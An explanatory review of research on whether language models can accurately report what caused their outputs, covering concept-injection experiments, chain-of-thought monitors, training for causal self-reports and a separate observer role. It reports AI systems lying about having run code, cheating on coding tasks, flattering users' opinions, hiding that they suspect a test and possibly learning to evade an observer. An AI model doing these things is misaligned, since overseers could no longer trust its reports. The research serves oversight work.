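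Lindsey considers two ways a model could answer the question. It could go back to the original sentence and work out again what it would have said, or it could use what it had already computed about its next word, which Lindsey calls its prior "intention". A model could also do something in between, because it can use activations from any stage of its earlier processing.

The result shows that the earlier activations matter, but not that the model consults an intention. Lindsey added the pattern while the model was processing the sentence, so the model may have later reprocessed the sentence as one that suggested bread. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, which shows that the pattern hadn't simply overwritten the text, but the pattern could still have given the sentence an association with bread.

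With the pattern added, the model's report is grounded in its earlier activations but wrong about why "bread" appeared in the reply. Lindsey put it there and would have done so whatever the activations were. The model seems to check whether the word fits its earlier state, and to accept the word if it does. In ordinary use this check would nearly always give the right answer, because the activations determine how likely each word is, but a word can fit the earlier state without having come from it.

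The model does even worse at explaining why the word came to mind. In one example it states an invented explanation confidently, while in the bread example it recognises that its explanation is bizarre and backs away from it. In both, the earlier activations help the model decide whether the word was its own, but they don't give it the reason the word came to mind.

The two abilities also seem to rely on different parts of the model. The most effective layer for detecting injected thoughts was about two-thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1. Adding a pattern at that layer did not affect whether the model accepted a forced word, and the most effective layer for that was slightly past halfway. A model that becomes good at detecting injected thoughts may therefore be no better at recognising its own outputs.

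### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured these separately, with 821 concepts and two large open models. The table gives the highest rate for each model across the layers they tried, counting only coherent answers. (The two rates for Qwen come from different layers.)

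| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials where there was none.

"Apple" was Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%, and made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the real concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They suggest that the correct guesses occur because the injected pattern makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, whether or not it has recognised anything.

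In one test of this idea, they stopped adding the pattern at the end of the question, so that it no longer pushed the model towards the word as it wrote its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. They also found that wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, as expected if the model guesses "apple" unless the pattern has time to push it towards something else.

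The activations may still contain more information about the concept than the guesses do. In an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, stored activations continued to distinguish the injected concept from others after the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information can persist in a model without being available to whatever produces its report. This is a general problem for self-explanation, because an outside tool might find the cause of an answer in a model's activations even though the model can't report it.

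Their control questions also make some of the detections less convincing. When they asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought, injections in many layers produced as many yes answers as they had for the original question. Injections in some layers did produce a clear difference between the two questions. But even in one of those layers, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it could feel hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thought, so a bias towards yes doesn't explain everything. Still, Lindsey's control questions may have been too different from the original to reveal such a bias.

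### What the input already gives away

Singh and colleagues challenge two kinds of evidence for introspection. The first comes from experiments in which a model seems to read its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, labeled sentences as belonging to one of two groups based on a model's activations, showed the model some of the labeled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could access the activations behind the labels.

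Singh and colleagues found that the text alone was enough to do the task. In one version, simple classifiers did as well as the model or better, using only the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. In another version, the labels corresponded to whether a sentence described something unethical, which a model can judge without examining its activations. When they created labels that did not correspond to any such meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label would have.

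The second kind of evidence is concept injection, where the text can't give away the answer because it is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues tested whether a model detects the injection itself or only that something is unusual. In their "gaslight" condition, they left the activations alone but added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected injections fairly well, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the choices were an injection, a manipulated prompt or neither, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "neither".

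The models may still have noticed something about their internal states. A prompt about an obsession changes a model's activations, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor a state without knowing where it came from. But a causal self-report needs to identify where the state came from. A user who asks "Was it my suggestion or the symptoms?" learns little if the model can report only that it is thinking about acid reflux.

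Singh and colleagues also argue that a system introspects in the strong sense only if it represents something *about* its internal states. A report that merely depends on those states is not enough. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative uses its activations to do so, and nobody calls this introspection. Nor would a program meet their standard by reporting that its activations had been altered whenever their overall size passed some threshold, even if it was right most of the time.

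This is a reasonable requirement for claims about self-awareness, but perhaps too strict for causal self-reports. If a simple mechanism reliably made a model say "your suggestion changed my answer" when it had, and not otherwise, the report would be useful even if the model did not represent its own states. However, none of these experiments found such a mechanism.

### How the detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how one open model, Gemma-3-27B, detects an injection. They found that certain features in its later layers, which they call *gates*, make it answer no by default. An injected pattern activates many features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates so that the model can answer yes. There are hundreds of thousands of possible evidence carriers, each with a small effect.

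To check this account, the researchers injected concepts but returned the top gates to their normal values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected something, resetting the gates reduced its success at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming seems to depend largely on other parts of the model.

This is good evidence that the report of an injection is grounded, because it traces the steps from the altered activations to the answer. It also fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that a model can detect an injection without knowing the concept. But a large collection of features that respond to unusual activations is closer to an anomaly detector than to an account of what caused a particular answer.

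The mechanism seems to develop late in training. The pretrained version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public versions from several stages of training. Reliable detection first appeared after a stage that trained the model to favor one response over another in a pair, though this stage didn't train it to detect injections.

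Training can also teach a model to deny what it might otherwise report. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model may therefore say it has noticed nothing because it was trained to deny having thoughts.

### Whether a preference and a report share a source

Injected thoughts are artificial, so it would be useful to test grounding for something a model has learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau did this for decision weights. They repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-32B. They trained the model on the choices of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine, but did not train it to report the decision weights.

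The model learned to make choices that matched the intended weights before it learned to accurately report the weights behind its choices. The table shows how well it did each.

| Training steps | Choices and intended weights | Reports and weights behind the choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues found that the later model differed in more than the quality of its choices, because it also relied on changes in earlier layers. They suggest that this places the preferences early enough for the model's existing ability to describe things to use them. To test this, they trained Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that had failed to report its weights accurately, and let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

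They then asked whether accurate reports used the same parts of the model as the choices. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns of contributions were. A similarity of 1 means the patterns are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

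The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The parts that mattered most for reports were in layer 38 in both groups, but those that mattered most for choices were in layer 38 for the accurate reporters and layer 49 for the others. This is evidence against causal bypassing in the accurate models, because their choices and reports seem to draw partly on the same stored preferences.

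The method can't yet show whether a single model's report is grounded, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer by an ungrounded route.

A shared source can also ground only some reports. It could ground the statement that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise, but not the claim that noise determined his last purchase.

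### From an unusual state to an ordinary cause

Most of the evidence for grounded reports of momentary states concerns activations that don't belong in their context, such as a pattern for bread in a conversation unrelated to bread. When the cause is ordinary, such as a user's suggestion of acid reflux, the model's activations should represent acid reflux, because the words are in the prompt. A mechanism that responds to unusual activations would not respond in this case, even if the suggestion had determined the model's diagnosis.

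A grounded answer to "Did my suggestion change your diagnosis?" has to depend on the suggestion's effect on the diagnosis, so detecting the suggestion wouldn't be enough either.

Researchers could test this by combining Lindsey's approach with a counterfactual edit. In the earlier example, the suggestion raised the rate of acid reflux diagnoses from 30% to 80%. Researchers would let the model answer normally in half the trials, and in the other half leave the suggestion in the prompt but block its influence on the activations that produce the diagnosis. They would keep only the trials in which the model replies "acid reflux", so that every transcript is identical, and then ask the model whether the suggestion changed its diagnosis. The correct answer is usually yes in the normal trials and always no in the blocked ones.

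| What the model's report depends on | Normal trials | Blocked trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the suggestion did | Usually yes | No |
| The transcript | Yes or no | The same answer |
| A belief that chatbots defer to users | Yes | Yes |
| Working out the diagnosis again without the suggestion | Yes or no | The same answer |
| Anything unusual in the activations | No | Possibly yes |

Only a report that depends on what the suggestion did would change in the right direction. None of the experiments on injected thoughts or decision weights made this comparison. It would be difficult because researchers would have to find the activations that carry the suggestion's influence and block them without affecting much else. They would also need trials that disturb the activations just as much but leave the influence intact, to check that the model wasn't responding to the disturbance itself.

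## Training models to report what drove their behaviour

Deleting a user's suggested diagnosis from a prompt and running the prompt again shows whether the suggestion changed the model's answer, and the result can be used as a training example. If the model nearly always says acid reflux with the suggestion and rarely without it, researchers can fine-tune it to answer yes to "Would you have given a different diagnosis if I hadn't suggested one?" They do this for thousands of prompts, including many where deleting the suggestion made no difference and the correct answer is no. Then they test the model on new prompts.

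The labels come from what the model did, so nobody has to know how the model works inside or judge whether an explanation sounds right. Avoiding that judgement is an advantage because Chen and colleagues found almost no relation between how plausible people find an explanation and how well it predicts behaviour. The method only covers causes that someone can edit, and how well it works depends heavily on what kind of report the model has to learn.

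### Getting the chain of thought to mention the cue

Hase and Potts apply the recipe to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They begin with 1,000 questions that contain planted cues, such as a professor's opinion. As in their hint test, a monitor reads the chain of thought and predicts what the model would have answered without the cue. If the monitor is right, the chain of thought becomes an example to imitate. If it is wrong, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the monitor predicts correctly, usually by stating that the cue influenced it.

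Training then makes the good reasoning more likely and the bad reasoning less likely, by reducing this quantity:

loss = −*R* log *p*(good) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(bad))

*p* is the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning and its answer, and *R* is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the monitor. The full formula includes a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite. Typically, about 80% of the original chains of thought pass and rewriting fixes about 90% of the rest, so 98% of the questions have a good example. Hase and Potts found this method five times as efficient as sampling many chains of thought and rewarding the good ones.

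Training with Hase and Potts's method raised the monitor's G-mean by about 35 points. The G-mean also penalises false admissions, so the models had not just learned to blame the cue every time. An earlier method from Turpin and colleagues used only cases where the monitor had missed a cue's influence, and rewrote the reasoning to admit that influence. Compared directly, the earlier method gained 5 points and Hase and Potts's gained 27, perhaps because the newer one also includes examples where the cue made no difference.

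Hase and Potts also tried the method on benchmark questions without planted cues. A language model wrote a related question for each one, for example by changing a mineral mixture to a gas mixture or "most" to "least". They kept only the pairs where the model and the monitor disagreed about the answer to the new question, so the monitor had to rely on the model's reasoning. Training improved the monitor's accuracy on these questions by only 2 points.

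The two gains are on different scales, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. One sentence is enough for the monitor to detect that the model is following the professor. To predict an answer about gases, the monitor needs evidence of what the model believes about gases, which reasoning about minerals may not contain. A model can therefore make a large gain on hint tests by learning to add one kind of sentence.

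### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues take much more varied examples from the prompt edits that CHIVE had already tested on odd behaviours in real conversations. The model sees its own response, followed by a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change some behaviour in it, and learns to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Half the claims were true.

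Claude Opus investigated the smaller model's behaviour, but the large Qwen model investigated its own. If a stronger model always designed the experiments, training might only pass on that model's knowledge. Developers of the most capable models also have no stronger model to use. An investigation cost $1 to $2 with Opus and less than a tenth of that with the large Qwen model.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave both models hint tests, which the training had not targeted. Some used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's own verdict added, and others used exam questions with cues like those of Hase and Potts. The model's response agreed with the cue in every case. The cue caused that response in half the cases, and in the other half the model would have given the same answer without it.

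This design helps distinguish causal reports from general ones. A model that knew only "I tend to follow hints" would answer yes every time and be wrong half the time. The table shows how often each model said that removing the cue would change its answer, when this was true ("caught") and when it was false ("false alarms"). For comparison, Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and answered the same question about the other model.

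| Who predicts | User's opinion: caught | User's opinion: false alarms | Exam cues: caught | Exam cues: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
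| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always reported that the cue had influenced it, while the large model almost never did. After training, the small model was very good at identifying the influence of a user's opinion, but it still wrongly reported an influence on about half of the exam questions that the cue hadn't affected. The large model still answered yes far too rarely. Its probabilities separated true claims from false ones better than its answers did, so a lower threshold for yes would have identified more of the true claims.

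Both models also improved on new CHIVE claims. Some of these came from PETRI, an automated tool that creates conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and neither model had been trained on its output. On every set, their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. On a larger set that included claims with vaguer causes, their AUROCs were 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus's.

Karvonen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier training in causal self-report had carried over to an entirely held-out setting, which makes these results the most encouraging of the group. But a yes-or-no prediction has little practical value when someone can simply run the edit.

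### Naming a cause without a suggestion

An answer to "Why did you do that?" is more valuable, since it could name a cause that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to give such answers, using the same investigations. The models learned to write first-person reports that give the likely causes, the experiments that support them and the causes that the experiments ruled out. The report on the randomNum mistake attributes it to the names "max" and "min" and states that the model gets the range right about 97% of the time when the names are "a" and "b".

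In the hint tests, they asked each model why it had given its answer, and a judge checked whether the explanation attributed the answer to the cue. The large model's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.64 of Opus reading the transcripts. The small model didn't improve. It had almost never mentioned the user's opinion before training. Afterwards it blamed the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't. Training had made the model willing to blame the user without teaching it when to do so. (Opus did no better on these cases, because it blamed the user's opinion every time.)

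The researchers then gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict the effects of edits in new CHIVE investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong. A weak predictor may still gain something from a roughly relevant explanation, but a strong one already predicts well from the transcript, so believing a false claim can reduce its accuracy more.

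Karvonen and colleagues got much the same results when they replaced the report with a short paragraph about the cause. This suggests that the report format isn't responsible, even though it trains a model to state the results of experiments that it hasn't run.

The training data may be a larger problem. The yes-or-no labels are measured results, but a language model wrote the explanations, and many of them are probably flawed. Open questions are also harder than yes-or-no questions because the model has to come up with candidate causes itself, instead of being given one, and then choose between them.

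The tests may also understate what the models learned. Training conversations were often long, with several plausible causes, while a hint test is short and has one obvious cue. When Karvonen and colleagues considered only investigations with a single clear trigger, every trained model named it more often than before training. They treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training explanations and the ones used for scoring.

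### When training changes the behaviour it describes

All of these methods also risk teaching a model to describe how it used to behave, because researchers collect the labels before training, and training changes the model. Suppose the model originally answered A with a hint and B without it, so the label is "Without the hint, my answer would change to B." If the trained model answers B with or without the hint, that label is now false.

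Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens in these cases. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on three tasks:

- exam questions with a hint;
- Reddit stories about a possible wrongdoing, where the cue presents the story in the first or the third person;
- requests that the model might refuse, where the cue gives the user a role, such as fiction writer.

In each task, the model learned to report whether its response would change without the cue and, if so, what the new response would be. The untrained model got at most 18% of these reports right.

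The loss function has two parts:

loss = average of [−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + *λ* × average of [KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))]

In the first part, *q* is a question about the effect of a cue, *e* is the explanation in the training data, and *p* gives the current model's probabilities. The term −log *p* is large when the model assigns the explanation a low probability and falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1, so reducing the term trains the model to give that explanation.

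The second part, called *regularisation*, discourages training from changing the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Here *x* is an ordinary prompt and *y* is a response to it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, *p*₀, and is zero if they are identical. *λ* sets the strength of the regularisation, and was 1 in the main experiments.

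Regularisation reduced the change in behaviour without eliminating it. Where the model's behaviour no longer matched the old label, Guo and colleagues checked whether its explanation agreed with the label or with the new behaviour. It agreed with the new behaviour 79% of the time on the exam questions, 82% on the Reddit stories and 63% on refusals, although no training example had described that behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*.

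Without regularisation, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Explanations therefore tracked changes in behaviour only when training was designed to prevent such changes, probably because a model learns to report on itself only while most of the labels are true of it. On the exam questions, the regularised model still gave the original model's answers, both with and without the hint, in about 86% of cases during training. For the unregularised model this fell to 54%, so many of the labels no longer described it, and training rewarded it for learning facts about the original model instead.

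Very little regularisation was enough. The effect appeared once *λ* reached about 0.005.

Guo and colleagues tested how many labels have to be true by rewriting them at every step of training, so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong at random. When at least 70% were correct, the model's explanations described its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, it stopped giving accurate explanations of either. The model's behaviour was equally far from the original throughout, so staying close to the original model apparently helps only because it keeps the labels true.

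The threshold of about 0.7 probably doesn't hold in general. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original but took all the explanations from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct explanations matched Qwen's only 53% of the time. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations dropped from 88% to 69%, but they still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's. Perhaps explanations from a similar model do less harm than random errors because the two models differ in systematic ways. Guo and colleagues also report that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, produced evidence against their account, which they call incomplete.

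### How the reports follow the behaviour

An explanation could match the new behaviour just because that behaviour is easier to predict, for example. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on up-to-date labels about the trained model. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the trained model itself. This advantage is harder to dismiss than one over an unrelated model, because the copy was nearly identical to the trained model and had better labels.

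They also added nonsense exam questions full of invented words and trained the model on answers to them, but not on explanations. The model then correctly explained the effect of hints on these questions 90.5% of the time. A version that had learned to explain itself but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted the first model's behaviour on them no better than chance. When they mixed in more realistic training data, such as real chat conversations or warm, sympathetic replies, the explanations again followed the changes in behaviour.

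Activation patching gives some idea of how this works. Guo and colleagues took pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations from one question to the other, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's answer. Then they made the same swaps while the model was explaining the hint's effect, and measured how far each one moved the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the regularised model and 0.527 in the unregularised one.

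Some correlation is expected, because a model has to read the question for both tasks. The increase from 0.527 to 0.89 suggests that much of what produces the regularised model's answers also produces its explanations of them.

That is what one would expect from self-simulation, which needs no labels about the new behaviour. Simulation is a better basis for a report than memorised facts about an earlier version of the model, but it doesn't require the model to recall what happened when it gave the original answer. The weaker result on refusals is consistent with simulation getting harder when the response is long free text. Each model also learned only one task, so the experiments don't show whether coupling would survive training as broad as that of Karvonen and colleagues.

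The method also has a practical limit. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, nearly every label is "My response would not change." The model can then score well by always giving that answer, without learning anything about itself.

### A separate role for answering questions

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* separates reporting from being a helpful assistant. It adds an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B that speaks about the assistant in the third person, and developers can reward the observer for accuracy alone. The assistant never sees the observer's answers, so asking it a question doesn't alter the rest of the conversation.

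The first of two training stages uses two kinds of examples, with 24,950 of each. In the first kind, the observer sees a user's message and predicts something about the reply, such as its opening words. In the second, the assistant is secretly instructed to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. The observer sees the reply but not the instruction, and answers questions such as whether the assistant did what the user asked.

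In the second stage the observer learns to reason before it answers. Many of the questions come from CHIVE, which the researchers ran on Qwen3.6-27B. The observer has to estimate how often a behaviour would occur after an edit, and it receives the reward

reward = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is its estimate and *y* is the measured rate, adjusted slightly because it comes from only ten responses. An estimate of 0.8 when the true rate is 0.6 earns 0.96. Other questions ask which of several replies the assistant would give, and the wrong options come from other models. In both stages, the assistant also writes replies to ordinary prompts, and extra training pulls its probabilities for those replies back towards the original model's. This keeps its behaviour from drifting too far.

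When the researchers gave similar training to the assistant itself and had it answer in the first person, its mean AUROC across five evaluations was 0.877, compared with 0.907 for the observer and 0.776 for the assistant without this training. So most of the gain comes from the training and less from the separate role. The exact benefit of the role is uncertain because the assistant's training left out the multiple-choice questions and some of the steps that limit drift.

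Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant the questions about its own new responses, it scored 0.892, close to the observer's 0.899 on the same responses.

The average combines quite different questions, only some of which call for a causal self-report.

| Evaluation | What the observer has to judge | Subject of the question | AUROC |
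| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims to be human or to have run code | Did the assistant lie? | What happened | 0.984 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | Should this action go ahead, or does it need review? | What happened | 0.985 |
| Wrong answers to a user with harmful aims | Was the assistant truthful about what it believed? | What happened | 0.814 |
| Sycophancy | Would the verdict change if the user had given no opinion? | What influenced it | 0.863 |
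| Value leakage | Would adding or removing an unrelated note shift the estimate? | What influenced it | 0.890 |

The evaluation in which users state harmful aims only partly tests whether a model can report what drove its behaviour. A user says they are designing a deadly weapon and then asks a chemistry question, and the assistant sometimes gives an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. The researchers find these cases by removing the harmful sentence, as in any counterfactual test. But they ask an observer only whether the assistant was truthful, so the observer could be right without knowing what led the assistant to lie.

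In one value-leakage item, the assistant estimates how many black spots all the world's giraffes have. When a note in the prompt says that the user will donate to a bad cause if the estimate exceeds a certain number, the assistant gives lower estimates. Half the evaluation questions ask what would happen if the user added such a note, so they require a prediction about a prompt the assistant hasn't seen. The other half show a prompt that contains the note and ask what removing it would do. Only these questions are about an influence on an actual output, and the observer tended to do worse on them.

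The two evaluations about influence average 0.88, while the coding and false-claim evaluations average 0.98. The observer does well on both kinds, but 0.907 somewhat overstates how well it reports causes.

Surprisingly little of that ability came from practice with causes. The first stage alone, with examples about what the assistant would say or had said, brought the mean AUROC to at least 0.904. When the observer reasoned before answering, the second stage raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, still well below its score without reasoning. The researchers suspect that this gap exists mainly because they scored the two kinds of answer differently.

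Labels also went stale in this training. When the researchers sampled new responses from the trained assistant, only 70% of the labels about predicted replies and 34% of those about hidden traits still applied. The observer did almost as well on the new assistant as on the old one, so its accuracy apparently didn't depend on the labels staying true. The researchers suggest training on fresh responses, which would keep the labels up to date but require more computation.

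### Confessing is not explaining

This work also differs from honesty training, which teaches a model to report what happened rather than what influenced it. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for training a model to confess to its misbehaviour. A confession such as "I told you the tests passed, but I never ran them" is an honest account of the model's conduct, but it leaves out what led the model to make the false claim. The user might need to know whether the cause was a deadline in the prompt or something that would also affect the next task.

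Honesty training can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. A sincere model may wrongly blame the deadline, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers sincerely denied that an item's position had affected their choice. But the training can help when a model has the information and is reluctant to give it. The observer researchers tested a general form of honesty training on Qwen3.6-27B, and asking the assistant afterwards gave a mean AUROC of 0.864. With an added instruction to be honest, it slightly outperformed the observer on sycophancy, at 0.868, but scored only 0.767 on value leakage. Perhaps an assistant can often tell that it has agreed with a user but needs other training to predict subtler effects.

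### Has the model learned about itself, or just about its habits?

A sceptic can say that this training only teaches a model a good theory of its own habits. It might learn that it gives way to users on close moral questions but not on arithmetic, then apply this to a transcript as an outsider would, without any information about what produced the particular answer. Karvonen and colleagues' results fit this view well, because a different model learned just as much from the same examples, and Opus did about as well by reading the transcripts. The researchers behind the observer acknowledge that it may also be modelling the assistant from the outside.

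A theory as crude as "I usually follow hints" would be useless on hint tests where half the answers had nothing to do with the hint. The model has to use details of the case, such as how strongly the question itself favours an answer. A fixed theory also doesn't explain Guo and colleagues' results, because it would have kept describing the old behaviour. In those results, at least, the reports seem to depend on how the model currently answers.

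One reply to the sceptic is that an accurate report is useful whatever its source. This seems correct for familiar kinds of question, where developers can measure how often the reports are right. A patient who asks whether their suggestion changed the diagnosis wants a correct answer, regardless of whether the model recalled a cause, simulated its own answer or applied a theory. Training brought Qwen3-8B, a small, cheap model, close to the accuracy of a far more capable one.

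The case for ignoring how a model produces its self-reports is weaker where developers can't measure their accuracy. A theory learned from typical cases will tend to fail on unusual ones, such as when a model that normally resists suggestions follows one, and those may be the cases people ask about. If a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so, no simple edit to the input can establish that cause, so nobody can count the errors in its reports. Developers would then have to judge a report by how the model produced it.

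The source also affects which model should do the reporting. If an outside model can learn the same theory from the same examples, developers may prefer it because it has no part in the behaviour it describes. An observer that shares the assistant's weights may pick up the assistant's faults. The researchers who trained the observer consider this plausible, since the training changed the assistant. They also advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.
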